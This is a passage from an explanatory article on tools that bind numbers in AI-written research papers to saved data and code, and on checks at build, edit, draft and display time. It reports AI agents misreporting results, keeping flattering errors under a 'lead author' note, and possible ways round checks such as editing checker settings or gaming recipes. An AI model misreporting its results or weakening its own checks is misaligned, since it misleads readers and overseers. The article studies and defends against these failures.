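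The rate is less impressive because the check isn't independent. The same verifier screens the drafts, and it can't detect errors within its own tolerance. The log isn't fully independent either, because the agent that runs the experiments also maintains it. If that agent mistyped a result in the log, a paper that repeated the mistake would pass. The main score in each paper has stronger backing, because the outline check compares it with the best experimental score, which a separate evaluation program assigns.

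Data-to-paper, the system by Ifargan and colleagues, ties each number to one particular value instead of a few lines of a log. The model writes the analysis code, but the platform runs it and saves the output files. Before the model writes the results section, the platform gives a unique label to every number in the material that the model will see. The model then has to wrap each number it writes in a link to the matching label. In simplified form, with made-up labels, part of the running example would be:

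```
The classifier reached \hyperlink{T1a}{81.5556}% accuracy.
```

A program checks that every number in the section has a link and that the link matches the label the platform assigned. If either check fails, the program sends the model a description of the error and an instruction to write a new version.

Data-to-paper's model still types the digits, and software checks them afterwards, so the check has to catch any typing error and get the model to fix it. In SymGen, the software inserts the digits, which rules out typing errors in any number that has a reference. However, data-to-paper's rule covers every number in the section, while SymGen doesn't stop its model from writing a number without a reference.

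Many numbers in a results section don't appear in any output, because the author has converted a unit or subtracted one value from another. For these, data-to-paper has a special form, `\num(formula, "explanation")`. The gain in the running example could be:

```
\num(\hyperlink{T1a}{81.5556} - \hyperlink{T1b}{75.1111},
     "Difference in accuracy, in percentage points")
```

The model types the two inputs, each with its own link, and the software does the subtraction when it builds the document. The software also adds the formula and the explanation to an appendix of notes. This is the only part of data-to-paper that works like SymGen, with software supplying digits the model never wrote.

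The paper may also need a value that the analysis never produced. In that case, the model is instructed to write "[unknown]", which gives it an alternative to inventing a number. If the platform finds that placeholder, it aborts the entire run so that a paper with a missing value doesn't reach a reader. Aborting seems drastic, given that a run takes about an hour.

The links remain in the finished paper, so a reader can click back from a number to its source. The gain of 6.4 would link to the note with the formula, which would link to the two accuracies in a table. The table links to its output file, and the file links to the lines of code that wrote it. In the version published in the journal *NEJM AI* in December 2024, Ifargan, Hafner and Kishony add that the platform logs every step, so it can replay a run and produce the same manuscript.

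That makes a paper much quicker to check, though somebody still has to read the code at the end of the chain. Even on simple tasks, 10 to 20% of the papers that data-to-paper wrote without human help contained fundamental errors, mostly in how the code handled the data or the statistics.

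## How can a report compute each number with saved code?

In the computed form of report-by-reference, the build step runs saved code to get each number, as Sweave did. Agents can use several existing tools that work this way, which differ mainly in how far the code is from the sentence where the number appears.

### Code in the document

Quarto keeps code and sentence in the same file. The author calculates a value in a block of code and then names it in the text, between backticks. For the running example, the first of these lines would go in a code block and the second in a paragraph:

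```
gain = f"{100 * (ours - baseline) / n:.1f}"

The classifier gained `{python} gain` points over the baseline.
```

The ".1f" rounds to one decimal, so the reader sees 6.4. R users write "r" instead of "python", and the older tool knitr has the same syntax without the braces.

Quarto's *Inline Code* recommends calculating a value in an ordinary code block first, rather than putting the whole calculation between the backticks, because inline expressions don't work with some Python libraries. A reader who wants to know where a number came from will therefore usually find a variable name in the sentence's source and have to look for the calculation elsewhere.

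Inline code also doesn't work everywhere. Quarto generally won't evaluate it in a document's title or in the caption setting of a code block, although an author can write the caption as ordinary text instead. In a Jupyter notebook, the editor doesn't evaluate it either, and the author has to build the document with an extra option. An agent viewing its notebook in the editor would see the code instead of 6.4, and might mistake this for an error and type the number.

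MyST-NB, which builds web pages and books from notebooks, has two kinds of reference. With the first, which MyST-NB's *Saving variables to embed (glue)* describes, the notebook stores a value under a key and the text cites that key. The reference can set how many decimals to show, so the stored value stays unrounded. Without that setting, every digit appears, as in "3.002277854531758".

The other kind prints the value that a variable has at that point in the document. In an example from MyST-NB's *Inline variable evaluation (eval)*, the same reference prints "My variable" and then, after a line of code changes the variable, "My new variable". If an agent reused the name "gain" for a second test set, any later reference meant for the first set would print the second set's gain.

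### A file of named values

Many scientists write papers in LaTeX, a typesetting language that can't run Python. It does have macros, which are short names that LaTeX replaces with longer text. An analysis script can therefore write a file of macros, one for each result:

```
\newcommand{\accOurs}{81.6}
\newcommand{\accBase}{75.1}
\newcommand{\accGain}{6.4}
```

The paper loads this file at the top, and the sentence contains "a gain of \accGain{} points". The DataLad Handbook's *Writing a reproducible paper* explains how to set this up with a few print statements. (Macro names can contain only letters, which is how one project came to have a macro called \valSrankSeventy, for a model with 70 million parameters.)

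A program called make can then run the script and typeset the paper with one command. It uses a list of which files depend on which others, and rebuilds a file only if a file it depends on is newer. This saves time, but the list has to be complete. In the DataLad Handbook's version, the macro file depends only on the analysis script, so make recalculates the numbers if an author edits the script but not if the author corrects the data. The old numbers then stay in place until someone deletes the macro file.

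*The Manuscript-as-Codebase Pattern* (2026), a blog post about a machine-learning paper, avoids this by listing every results file as well. Before the project used macros, a review of the draft found a percentage in the abstract that was wrong by several points, because someone had updated the table but not the abstract. After the switch, the inconsistencies reviewers still found were about interpretation. This is one project's account of itself, but one would expect this result if the abstract and the table take the number from the same file.

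### Whole articles

Some tools apply the idea to a whole article, including the figures. *Reproducible scientific articles* (2021) introduced showyourwork!, a free tool that does this. The author keeps the article in a repository on GitHub, which is a shared folder with a full history of changes. Whenever the author uploads a change, GitHub's computers rebuild the PDF, as showyourwork!'s *Introduction* explains. Small badges in the PDF link to the exact versions of the files used to build it.

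For a number in a sentence, showyourwork! has a command called \variable. In the example in showyourwork!'s *Intro to Snakemake*, a script works out the age of the universe from a dataset and writes it to a small text file, rounded to three decimals. The author then writes:

```
... the age of the universe to be \variable{output/age_of_universe.txt} Gyr.
```

The author also writes a short rule that names the dataset, the script and the text file. Whenever the dataset or the script changes, the tool recalculates the age and rebuilds the article.

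The tool does not check what the text file contains. According to showyourwork!'s *LaTeX stuff*, the file can hold any text, including a whole table or "even AI-generated text". An agent could type 6.5 into the file, and the article would print it.

Rxiv-Maker, by Saraiva and colleagues, does much the same for authors who prefer Markdown, a simpler way to format text. To save time, it stores a fingerprint of each figure's script and data, and redraws the figure only when the fingerprint changes.

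In their own paper, Saraiva and colleagues compute the arXiv total with a block of Python in the manuscript, which downloads the latest counts at every build. The sentence that gives this total also says that the submissions were made "over 36 years", which the code computes by subtracting the first calendar year from the last and adding one. This counts 1991 and 2026 as full years, but they built the paper on 9 July 2026, when at most 35 and a half years had passed.

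Rxiv-Maker also has a command that checks a manuscript for missing figures, broken cross-references and badly formatted citations, but not for typed numbers. That omission is reasonable for people who chose the tool to avoid typing numbers, but an agent needs a command that checks for typed numbers too.

### A recipe for each number

PaperAnchor, by Nguyen and Bagci, requires separate code for every number that the agent adds or changes. In its ordinary mode the agent still types the digits, but it puts a tag after them, which is invisible in the finished paper:

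```
a gain of 6.4\src{gain} points
```

It then writes a recipe with the same key in a separate file:

```
@source("gain", means="classifier accuracy minus baseline accuracy, in points")
def gain():
    rows = load("predictions.csv")
    ours = sum(r["classifier"] == r["answer"] for r in rows)
    base = sum(r["baseline"] == r["answer"] for r in rows)
    return 100 * (ours - base) / len(rows)
```

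The first line links the recipe to the tag and states in words what the number means. The rest is a Python function that returns the unrounded value, here 6.4444. The checker runs the function, records which files it opens and compares the result with the printed number. If *r* is the recipe's value, *v* the printed value and *d* the number of decimals printed, the number passes when:

```
|r − v| ≤ ½ · 10^(−d)
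```

A number printed with one decimal can differ from the recipe's value by at most 0.05. The printed 6.4 differs by 0.0444 and passes, while 6.5 would differ by 0.0556 and fail. If the agent printed 6.44, it would have to be within 0.005. A value exactly halfway between two candidates can be rounded up or down, so 0.25 could appear as 0.2 or 0.3.

When a number fails, the agent gets a message with the recipe's value and instructions to check whether the recipe calculates the quantity described in the sentence. If it does, the agent should change the number, not the recipe.

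The recipe must read data that hasn't changed since the session began. It may not use files in the paper's own folder or written notes, which may be out of date. It also may not call a rounding function, because it could then round the two accuracies to 81.6 and 75.1, subtract them and return 6.5, and the wrong gain would pass.

These rules won't stop deliberate cheating. A recipe could open the predictions, ignore them and return 65 divided by 10. The recipe would pass because neither constant equals the printed 6.5, but anyone who read it would see the trick.

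Whole numbers below 10 don't need a recipe unless they are percentages, because most of them are small counts or section numbers. This exemption saves work, but it also lets an agent write "the best method on 7 of 9 datasets" without a recipe for either number.

Nguyen and Bagci tried the check on the 300 numbers from agents' drafts that they had already audited. The model that had written each draft then wrote recipes for its numbers, without changing the text. The check caught 12 of the 13 numbers that both model auditors had called wrong, and 14 of the 16 errors that people had found. It missed the other two errors because their recipes calculated a slightly different quantity from the one in the sentence.

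It also flagged 24 of the 193 correct numbers (12%). For eight of these, the recipe calculated the wrong thing, and for seven it read a written note. Most of the other nine had no tag or no working recipe.

An earlier checker by the same team looked for a matching value among the saved results. It caught only 1 of the 13 errors and flagged 22 correct numbers. The agents had mostly calculated new results from the raw files, so the right value often wasn't saved anywhere. This is a good reason to compute numbers rather than take them from a log, at least when the agent keeps analyzing while it writes.

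### The running example in full

In generate mode, the agent writes \val[1]{gain}, where 1 is the number of decimals, instead of typing the digits. The command "paperanchor fill" then runs the recipe, rounds the result and puts it in the text. The checker therefore only has to enforce the rules about data, constants and rounding. Nguyen and Bagci recommend this mode for sections with many results.

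The report can also give the relative cut in errors. The classifier is wrong on 83 of the 450 items and the baseline on 112, so the classifier makes 29 fewer errors, and 29 divided by 112 is 25.9%. Here are the other three recipes:

```
@source("acc", means="accuracy (%) of the classifier on all test items")
def acc():
    rows = load("predictions.csv")
    right = sum(r["classifier"] == r["answer"] for r in rows)
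    return 100 * right / len(rows)

@source("base", means="accuracy (%) of the baseline on all test items")
def base():
    rows = load("predictions.csv")
    right = sum(r["baseline"] == r["answer"] for r in rows)
    return 100 * right / len(rows)

@source("cut", means="fall in errors from baseline to classifier, as % of baseline errors")
def cut():
    rows = load("predictions.csv")
    ours = sum(r["classifier"] != r["answer"] for r in rows)
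    base = sum(r["baseline"] != r["answer"] for r in rows)
    return 100 * (base - ours) / base
```

And this is the text that the agent writes:

```
The classifier reached \val[1]{acc}\% accuracy, against \val[1]{base}\%
for the baseline, a gain of \val[1]{gain} points. It made \val[1]{cut}\%
fewer errors. A quarter fewer errors would save users a lot of time.
```

The build turns it into:

```
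The classifier reached 81.6% accuracy, against 75.1% for the baseline,
a gain of 6.4 points. It made 25.9% fewer errors. A quarter fewer
errors would save users a lot of time.
```

An agent that worked out the cut from the rounded percentages would get 26.1% instead of 25.9%.

Now suppose that someone finds a bug in the classifier and runs it again, and it is right on 352 items instead of 367. The recipes stay as they are. The next build gives:

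| In the text | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier's accuracy | 81.6% | 78.2% |
| Baseline's accuracy | 75.1% | 75.1% |
| Gain | 6.4 points | 3.1 points |
| Cut in errors | 25.9% | 12.5% |
| Last sentence | "A quarter fewer errors" | "A quarter fewer errors" |

Three of the four numbers change without anyone editing the text, and the fourth correctly stays the same. But the last sentence is now wrong, because the cut is only an eighth, not "a quarter". PaperAnchor doesn't detect the error because "a quarter" contains no digits.

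In ordinary mode, the three old numbers would fail the check, and the agent would have to retype them. In either mode, the new predictions must be in place before the writing session starts, because the checker rejects data files that change during the session.

A LaTeX package called dataref can catch the stale sentence. Dietrich (2022), in *The dataref package*, describes a command that tests a condition during the build and stops if it is false. His example is the phrase "more than thirty infected mice", with a test that the number of mice is above 30. If a script had stored the cut in errors under the name "/cut", the agent could write:

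```
A quarter fewer errors\drefassert{abs(data("/cut") - 25) < 3}
```

The build would now stop unless the cut was between 22% and 28%. However, the agent has to recognize that the phrase depends on a result and choose the limits. The package also has an option that turns these errors into warnings, so a system that relied on the tests would need to keep the agent from turning that option on.

Authors easily overlook such phrases. *The Manuscript-as-Codebase Pattern* says that its paper has no typed numerical values in the prose. In its sample sentence, macros print one measurement for each of two models, and the result is then described as "effectively constant across an order of magnitude in width". The models have 70 million and 160 million parameters, so the larger is only a little over twice the size of the smaller.

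### Tables and figures

A table needs many values at once, so a script usually produces them in a loop. The DataLad Handbook gives an example from an eye-movement study that measures how well two people and a program agree about what the eyes were doing. Comparing three pairs across three kinds of eye movement and three kinds of image or video gives 27 values. A few lines of code calculate them all and give each a macro name, such as \kappaRAMNimgFix. The author then puts these names in the table's cells.

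Names like these would be easy to put in the wrong cell. In *The Manuscript-as-Codebase Pattern*, a script writes the whole table, including the layout, so nobody places the values by hand. That seems safer for agents too, because the code that selects a value can also set its row and column.

Figures work in a similar way. In showyourwork!, the author names the script that draws a figure, and the build runs it when needed. An icon next to the caption links to the script. Photographs and hand-drawn diagrams go in a separate folder, so a reader of the repository can tell which images weren't made by code. An agent shouldn't be able to put a chart in that folder.

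Labels on a chart can also go out of date. In *PaperOps*, Stein (2024) demonstrates a paper that compares two ways of fitting a line to noisy data. One command reruns the experiments and updates the paper, so when he increases the number of experiments from 25 to 800, the count, the statistics and the scatter plot all change. But he adds circles and text to the plot by hand in a drawing program, because placing them with code often takes far longer. The drawing loads the new plot automatically, but the circles stay where he put them, even if the points they marked have moved.

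### Units and intervals

Most of these tools insert only the digits, and the author types the unit. In the showyourwork! example, "Gyr" (billions of years) is typed in the sentence. If someone changed the script to give the age of the universe in millions of years, the article would state it as more than 13,000 billion years.

The dataref package can store the unit with the value. Dietrich shows how it prints the two together, converts between units such as milliseconds and hours, and enforces the right combination of units in a calculation. The package also has named operations for common comparisons, such as "decrease percent from", which requires the author to state the starting value. This helps prevent dividing by the wrong total, an easy mistake with relative changes. In the running example, dividing the drop of 29 errors by the classifier's 83 instead of the baseline's 112 would give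 a cut of 34.9%.

PaperAnchor has no general system of units, but its recipes still caught the worst unit error in the audit, where an agent had printed 24 points as 48. The checker is less strict about percentages. A recipe may return either a percentage or a fraction, which is convenient but could let an error through. If a recipe returned 0.5, meaning half a percent, the checker would apparently accept a printed 50%.

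An interval needs a reference for each end. A standard formula gives a 95% confidence interval of 78.0% to 85.1% for the classifier's accuracy, so the agent would write two more recipes. The "95%" is also a percentage in the text, but it is a convention that no data can confirm. Nguyen and Bagci suggest a list of allowed values for cases like this.

The code behind an interval is also easy to get wrong. MyST-NB's page on stored values has an example with 10,000 simulated measurements. To estimate the uncertainty in their mean, the code draws 1,000 random samples of 10,000 measurements each and should then take the mean of each sample. But it averages across the samples instead of within them, so it gets 10,000 means of 1,000 measurements each. The page prints an interval of 2.990 to 3.015, about three times as wide as the correct one, which would be roughly 2.998 to 3.006. The error is harmless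 in a page about formatting, but a paper built this way would print the wrong interval at every build.

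## What stops the agent from typing a number anyway?

Every design described so far works only if the agent writes a reference where it could have typed the digits. The prompt can include this rule, but agents don't reliably follow such rules. When Nguyen and Bagci gave a writing agent the rules for recipes and a command for checking its numbers, its papers had nearly as many errors as they did with neither.

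A stricter system runs a check whether or not the agent asks for one. The check can run at five points:

| When the check runs | What it inspects | What happens if a number fails |
|---|---|---|
| At the build | Digits that don't come from a reference | The build stops |
| After each edit | All tagged numbers, and new numbers without a tag | The agent gets a message, but the edit stays |
| Before each edit | Numbers that the edit adds or changes | The software refuses the edit |
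| After drafting | Numbers in the draft, against a registry of measured values | The system rejects the draft or blanks the number |
| At display | Numbers that the model has tied to a source | The reader sees a warning |

### At the build

The most direct rule is that the build fails if the text contains a digit outside a reference. A program removes the references and searches the rest for digits. In the running example, "a gain of \val[1]{gain} points" would pass, while "a gain of 6.5 points" would stop the build.

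Papers also contain many digits that aren't results, such as years, table numbers, the 95 in "95% confidence interval" and model names like GPT-5.4. So the program needs a list of exceptions, and any exception can let a typed result through. If the list allows "95%" because it is a common confidence level, an agent can also type an accuracy of 95%.

Data-to-paper comes close to this rule, since it sends back any results section that has a number without a link. PaperAnchor is less strict at this stage. Its command for checking a whole paper reruns the recipe of every tagged number, but it can't check untagged numbers this way because they have no recipe. Nguyen and Bagci suggest a separate report listing the numbers the agent never tagged.

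To stop a build, a checker has to signal failure in a form that other programs recognize, which by convention is an exit code other than 0. PaperAnchor's command follows this convention, so it can run on a server whenever someone uploads a new version of the paper. The claim checker in SciTeX, a Python toolkit for researchers, also returns such a code, and a settings file determines which problems count as errors or only as warnings. An agent that could edit this file could turn its own errors into warnings, so the settings need the same protection as the log.

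### At the edit

A build may not run until long after the agent typed the number. A hook can check for typed numbers earlier. Hooks are programs that the agent's software runs automatically at set moments, and the agent can't choose whether they run. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can run a hook before or after a tool call, or when the agent is about to finish.

PaperAnchor uses hooks in two ways. In feedback mode, its default, a hook reruns every recipe after each change to the paper and sends the agent a list of the numbers that fail. For the wrong gain in the running example, the list would contain a line like this:

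```
6.5 (key gain): recipe gives 6.4444, which does not round to 6.5
```

The edit stays in place, and nothing prevents the agent from ignoring the message and finishing with the 6.5 still in the paper.

In gate mode, a hook applies each edit to a copy of the paper and rejects the edit if a number it adds or changes fails the check. If the agent changes the file with a shell command instead of the editing tool, the hook undoes the change.

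This would miss an error in a sentence that the agent never touches, so another hook runs when the agent tries to finish and sends it back to work if any tagged number still fails. By default, it does this at most three times. The limit prevents an endless loop, but an agent that keeps trying to finish can eventually do so with a wrong number.

Hooks can also break without anyone noticing. Nguyen and Bagci had three such failures in their early runs. Some hooks timed out and did nothing, because checking a long paper can take more than Claude Code's default limit of 60 seconds. Others looked for the paper in the wrong folder after the agent changed folders. An early version covered only the editing tools, so it missed changes that an agent made through the shell. In all three cases, the broken hook looked the same as one that had found no errors. PaperAnchor can now log every decision, and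 running it without the log seems unwise.

### After drafting

Some systems let the agent write a whole draft, then check the draft's numbers against a registry of values that the experiments produced. *AutoResearchClaw* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, which takes a research idea through 23 stages to a finished paper.

AutoResearchClaw builds its registry from experiment results. For each condition (version of the experiment), the registry stores the average result, the standard deviation and the result of every run. The writing agent can read the registry but can't change it. The code that runs the experiments has to report its results through a module it can't change, so it can't redefine how the system measures success.

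Before the agent writes, the system fills in the results tables from the registry and puts them in the agent's prompt, so the agent doesn't have to type the values in them. It still types the numbers in its sentences.

When the draft is ready, a program extracts every number and looks for it in the registry under the right condition. If a number in the abstract, the experiments section or the results section has no match, the system rejects the document. In other sections, it replaces an unmatched number with a visible placeholder.

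Before drafting, the system also checks whether the experiments produced any usable measurements, and refuses to write a paper if they didn't. In one set of tests, 11 of the 13 runs that failed to produce a valid paper stopped at this point. The causes included missing software, a dataset that wouldn't load and experiments too large for the time allowed. Liu and colleagues defend the refusal as a safety measure, but they would like the system to also explain what went wrong.

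To test the registry, they ran the system on ten topics with and without it, three times per topic, and kept the best paper each time. A paper counted as accepted if it scored at least 5 out of 10. Three papers were accepted with the registry and five without it, but three of those five contained values that appeared in no measurement record. A manual audit found no such values in the papers written with the registry. Ten topics are too few to estimate how often agents invent numbers, but the result suggests that a system judged only by its acceptance rate would do better without the registry.

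The registry can't verify that a measurement is useful. In one run, the system compared eight ways of testing a model on small datasets, and all eight came out with zero bias and zero variance, a clear sign that the experiment had gone wrong. The paper still passed the check because the zeros were real logged values.

The system may also reject correct numbers. Liu and colleagues mention only averages, standard deviations and individual runs as contents of the registry. In the running example, the registry would hold the two accuracies but apparently not the difference between them, so the system might reject a correct gain of 6.4.

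Adding more values to the registry would help with this but would also make accidental matches more likely. Nguyen and Bagci tested this on ten code repositories that held between about 3,000 and 579,000 values each. They shifted every decimal number in the papers, usually by 2, and searched the repositories for both the real and the shifted numbers. They found matches for 95% of the real numbers and 91% of the shifted ones. AutoResearchClaw has some protection because it searches within one condition, and its registries are probably much smaller.

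### Blanked tables and the B07 case

*One Reflection Is Not Enough* (Ma, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes SAGE, a research system built on top of AutoResearchClaw. SAGE is designed mainly to recover from failed experiments, but it also checks numbers differently from AutoResearchClaw.

Before the agent starts drafting, SAGE gives it a list of the values it may report, including comparisons between pairs of conditions. SAGE also tells the agent to leave out the "±" after a result if the experiment didn't measure variation.

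After drafting, a program called a sanitizer compares each number in the tables with the registry and replaces any that isn't within 1% of a registered value with three dashes. This is stricter than the 5% tolerance in the system by Meng and colleagues, and it would catch the 84.8% typed for 81.8% in Nguyen and Bagci's scenario. It would not catch the wrong gain in the running example, because 6.5 is within 1% of 6.4444, though PaperAnchor's rounding rule rejects it.

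The sanitizer checks only tables, so a number that it removes from a table can remain in the text. This happened in a paper on topic B07, which compared methods for simulating the metabolism of the bacterium *E. coli*. The experiment produced real measurements, and the abstract and text gave a growth rate of 0.4678 per hour, 49 active reactions, and a running time of 4.74 seconds, about 4,700 times that of the basic method. But the sanitizer had blanked the matching cells in the tables. One table had three bold dashes as the best value in its column, and another gave the ratio of running times as "4,---×".

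That half-erased ratio looks like the result of a bug that Ma and colleagues found during their evaluation. The sanitizer treated the digits between commas as separate numbers, so it turned 13,365,000 into "13,---,000". The bug blanked 24 values in one paper. Ma and colleagues fixed it and restored the values.

An AI judge gave the B07 paper, which had real data, 5 out of 10. A paper on the same topic got 6 when the system ran without SAGE's method of recovering from failures, although that version measured nothing and reported no results. The scoring rules reward a paper for admitting gaps and penalize it for contradicting itself, so these scores are reasonable, but they are still a poor result for a safeguard.

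B07 was an extreme case, but all eight SAGE papers in one round of reviews had blank or damaged tables. Ma and colleagues suggest filling the table cells from the registry. Report-by-reference would go further, because the sentence and the table would both get the growth rate from the same saved value, so it couldn't be missing from only one of them.

### At display

The last chance to check a number is when software shows it to the reader. *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* proposes checking numbers then in chat applications that answer questions from official statistics.

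When the model looks up a figure, the data source returns a structured claim, a record with an identifier, the quantity, the country or other subject, the date, the value and the unit. The model still types the number in its answer, but it puts the number inside a tag with the claim's identifier:

```
Claim:    0328, GDP growth, Philippines, 2024, 5.69201612823412, %
Written:  The economy grew by <claim id="0328">5.69</claim>%.
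```

The display program finds the claim and compares the two values. It marks the number as verified if they match and adds a warning if they don't. A number without a tag appears with neither a mark nor a warning.

What counts as a match depends on a policy that the application or the data provider chooses. With *s* as the number shown and *c* as the value in the claim, the main options are:

```
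Exact:      s = c
Rounded:    s and c are equal after rounding both to d decimals
Tolerance:  |s − c| ≤ max(δ, ρ·|c|), and the text says "about" or similar
```

Here δ is a fixed margin and ρ is a margin relative to the claim's value. Another option accepts different notations for the same amount, such as "5K" for 5,000.

The choice of policy matters because readers who see many warnings about correctly rounded numbers will probably learn to ignore them. Solatorio's demonstration used an exact policy, so the 5.69% in the example above got a warning even though the model had rounded it correctly.

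The rounding policy has the opposite problem, because it rounds the number shown as well as the claim. If the claim is 5.7 and the policy allows rounding to a whole number, an answer of "6%" is fine, but "6.4%" would also get the verified mark, because 6.4 and 5.7 both round to 6. PaperAnchor avoids this by taking the number of decimals from the printed number.

The model can't mark its own numbers as verified. The display program works out each number's status from the claim, so typing a check mark or the word "verified" next to a number doesn't change its status. The sample code also removes any marks already in the text before adding new ones.

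However, the model decides which numbers to tag, and PCN lets the untagged ones through. Solatorio reports that models tagged a reasonable share of their numbers in early experiments, but gives no figures. PCN also doesn't yet cover values calculated from several claims. In the running example, PCN could mark the two accuracies, but it could mark the gain only if the data source returned the gain as a separate claim.

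The World Bank offers software packages for PCN in JavaScript and Python, and suggests using them for scientific and medical statistics as well as its own data. Many of the most important numbers in a scientific paper are differences, ratios and averages, so they might all appear without a mark. Readers would then have to know that a missing mark means "unchecked" and treat the paper's main results with suspicion.

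### Comparing the options

Nguyen and Bagci tested which of these arrangements removes errors. They prepared 24 papers, three from each of eight research repositories. At the start, every tagged number agreed with its recipe.

They then changed up to six of the printed numbers in each paper but did not change the recipes. Four changes made the paper's own method look 6 to 13% better, and the other two changed only the last digit. One repository had no numbers suitable for the last-digit changes, so its three papers got four errors each. In total, they planted 138 errors, 96 of them flattering.

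Claude Sonnet 5.5 revised each paper once in response to an AI review, which also asked for new analyses. It did this under seven arrangements, starting each time from the same papers with the same errors and the same reviews:

| Arrangement | Errors left per paper | Errors corrected, of 138 |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 3.08 | 61 |
| Rules and check offered in the prompt | 2.96 | 67 |
| Random refusals | 2.71 | 73 |
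| Audit of the finished paper | 0.12 | 135 |
| Message after each edit | 0 | 137 |
| Gate | 0 | 138 |
| Generate mode | 0 | 138 |

(A few errors disappeared because the agent deleted the number, including one in the group that got messages.)

With no check, the agent corrected 44% of the errors by working through the review. Offering the check in the prompt improved this only slightly, and the difference could easily be due to chance. No errors remained in the three arrangements that ran the check automatically.

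The gate's success must have come mainly from checking the numbers and returning the right values, rather than from making the agent more careful by interrupting it and making it try again. In the test with random refusals, the software refused edits that touched numbers about as often as the gate did, but it chose them at random and gave only a general reminder that numbers should follow from the data. This left 65 of the 138 errors in place, compared with 74 when there was no check.

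In one session with messages, the six planted errors included a result changed from +0.75 to +0.80. The agent's first edit happened to fix two of the errors. The hook then listed the other four with the values from their recipes, and the agent corrected them all without changing a recipe.

The gate did no better than the messages, although it took the agent more than twice as many turns. An agent could have defeated either check by changing a recipe until it gave the wrong number, but none did.

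The audit at the end was nearly as effective. Opus 5.5 checked each finished paper against the data and sent its findings to the writing agent for a second session, which left three errors in 24 papers. The difference between the audit and the messages was not statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. But after the audit, the agent also changed 14 numbers that had matched their recipes. Thirteen of these were in one paper, where the auditor's choice of which models to count differed from the one in the recipes.

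### Agents with a reason to keep the errors

In the main trial, the agent had no particular reason to protect a wrong number, so Nguyen and Bagci repeated part of the trial with a note from the "lead author" in the prompt. The note told the agent not to weaken the headline results and to keep every number about the paper's own method at least as favorable as in the draft. The agent had to disobey the note to correct any of the 96 flattering errors.

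With messages or the gate, the agent corrected all 96 anyway. This is encouraging, but the note may not have put much pressure on the agent. When the check was only offered in the prompt, so that no automatic check would have interfered with following the note, the agent corrected 53 of the flattering errors with the note and 54 without it. Nguyen and Bagci acknowledge that an agent that had learned in training to protect its results would be a harder test.

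They also tried other writing models. When the check was optional, Haiku 5.5 left 0.83 errors per paper. Opus 5.5 left none, in a smaller test with eight papers and 46 errors. These models may have used the check more than Sonnet, or they may have worked more carefully, since both took several times as many turns. Nguyen and Bagci didn't record whether the models ran the check and didn't test them without it, so the reason is unclear.

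Neither model left any errors when it received messages after each edit. But Opus deleted 7 of the 46 wrong numbers instead of correcting them, and a reader might have wanted the correct values.

Automatic messages also helped with problems other than wrong values. In these follow-up tests, agents that only had the offer finished with 35 new tagged numbers that failed the check. Only 3 were wrong according to their own recipes, while 20 had recipes that broke a rule, for instance by not reading any data, and 12 failed because the checker misread the typesetting. Agents that got messages finished with no new tagged numbers that failed the check.

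These results come from eight repositories and three Claude models working in Claude Code, so other models might respond differently. The errors were unusually easy for PaperAnchor to find, because Nguyen and Bagci planted them only in numbers that already had a working recipe. If the recipe calculates the wrong quantity, neither a message nor a gate will flag the wrong number, and generate mode will print it.

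The trial also didn't cover sessions in which the agent leaves the paper unchanged. In feedback mode, the hook runs only after a change, so an agent that reads a paper with errors and decides not to edit it will never get a message. The gate would still catch the errors when the agent tried to finish.

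## Can a correct number be attached to the wrong claim?

A reference guarantees where a number came from, but not that it is the number the sentence needs. Suppose that 8 of the classifier's 450 answers in the running example were unreadable, so the results file has a blank for each. The figure of 81.6% counts those 8 as wrong. An agent might write this recipe instead:

```
@source("acc", means="accuracy (%) of the classifier")
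def acc():
    rows = [r for r in load("predictions.csv") if r["classifier"] != ""]
    right = sum(r["classifier"] == r["answer"] for r in rows)
    return 100 * right / len(rows)
```

The recipe drops the blanks and returns 367 out of 442, or 83.0%. It follows all of PaperAnchor's rules, since it reads the original data, contains no typed result and leaves the rounding to the checker. The calculation is also valid, because 83.0% of the readable answers were right. But someone who reads that the classifier "reached 83.0% accuracy" on a test of 450 items will assume it got 83.0% of the 450 right. If the baseline's recipe still divides by 450, the gain also grows from 6.4 points to 7.9.

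The 83.0% is a neighbouring quantity, a correctly computed value that is close to the one the sentence describes but isn't the same. Misattribution is a similar mistake, in which a real value from the agent's files appears in the report for the wrong experiment, metric, model or run. If an agent wrote {eval.baseline} where it needed {eval.classifier}, it would misattribute the baseline's accuracy to the classifier, and the build would print the number without raising an error.

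### Real numbers in the wrong place

The best evidence on misattribution comes from papers that AI agents wrote for a benchmark in *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026). The benchmark gave nine agents 15 open research problems in fields such as quantum computing and materials science. Ten scientists, most with ties to US national laboratories, proposed the problems as follow-ups to their own papers. Each agent had to run the experiments and write a paper, and its instructions required every number to trace back to a log.

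GPT-6 Astra then judged the integrity of all 135 papers, and only 21 passed. One failed question was enough to fail a paper. In 85 papers the judge found numbers that contradicted the recorded evidence, and in 90 it found that the paper didn't match the code. Only two papers presented hard-coded values as computed results.

The number of passes depends on the judge. Of 30 papers that both judged, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 12 and GPT-6 Astra passed 6. GPT-6 Astra was also one of the nine agents, and it passed 11 of its own 15 papers. However, both judges found the fewest problems in papers by OpenAI's models.

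A failed integrity check could mean that the agent invented its results. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026), which also compared the judges, looked for the source of 256 numbers from 18 of the papers. It left out whole numbers, most of which are counts or years.

Of the 256 numbers, 45 were settings or had been extracted by mistake. For 158 of the other 211, the annotators found a saved result that matched what the paper described. Of the remaining 53 unsupported numbers, 47 appeared in the agent's files only as the value of something else, and 6 didn't appear as results anywhere. The sample oversampled numbers that an automatic checker had approved. After weighting to correct for this, 81% of the unsupported numbers were real values from the wrong source.

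These are examples of the main patterns:

| Mix-up | In the paper | In the agent's files |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong statistic | An error of 0.045 for the proposed method | A standard deviation of 0.0453 from a different run |
| Wrong model | A fidelity of 0.9992 for the proposed method | The baseline's fidelity, 0.99920 |
| Wrong average | A mean error over three runs | The error from a single run |
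| Wrong condition | An error of 0.144 for a control | An error of 0.1437 for a different version of the model |
| Unrelated line | An overhead of 1.57 times | A step that took 1.57 seconds |
| Setting | A result of 0.1000 | A value in a configuration file |

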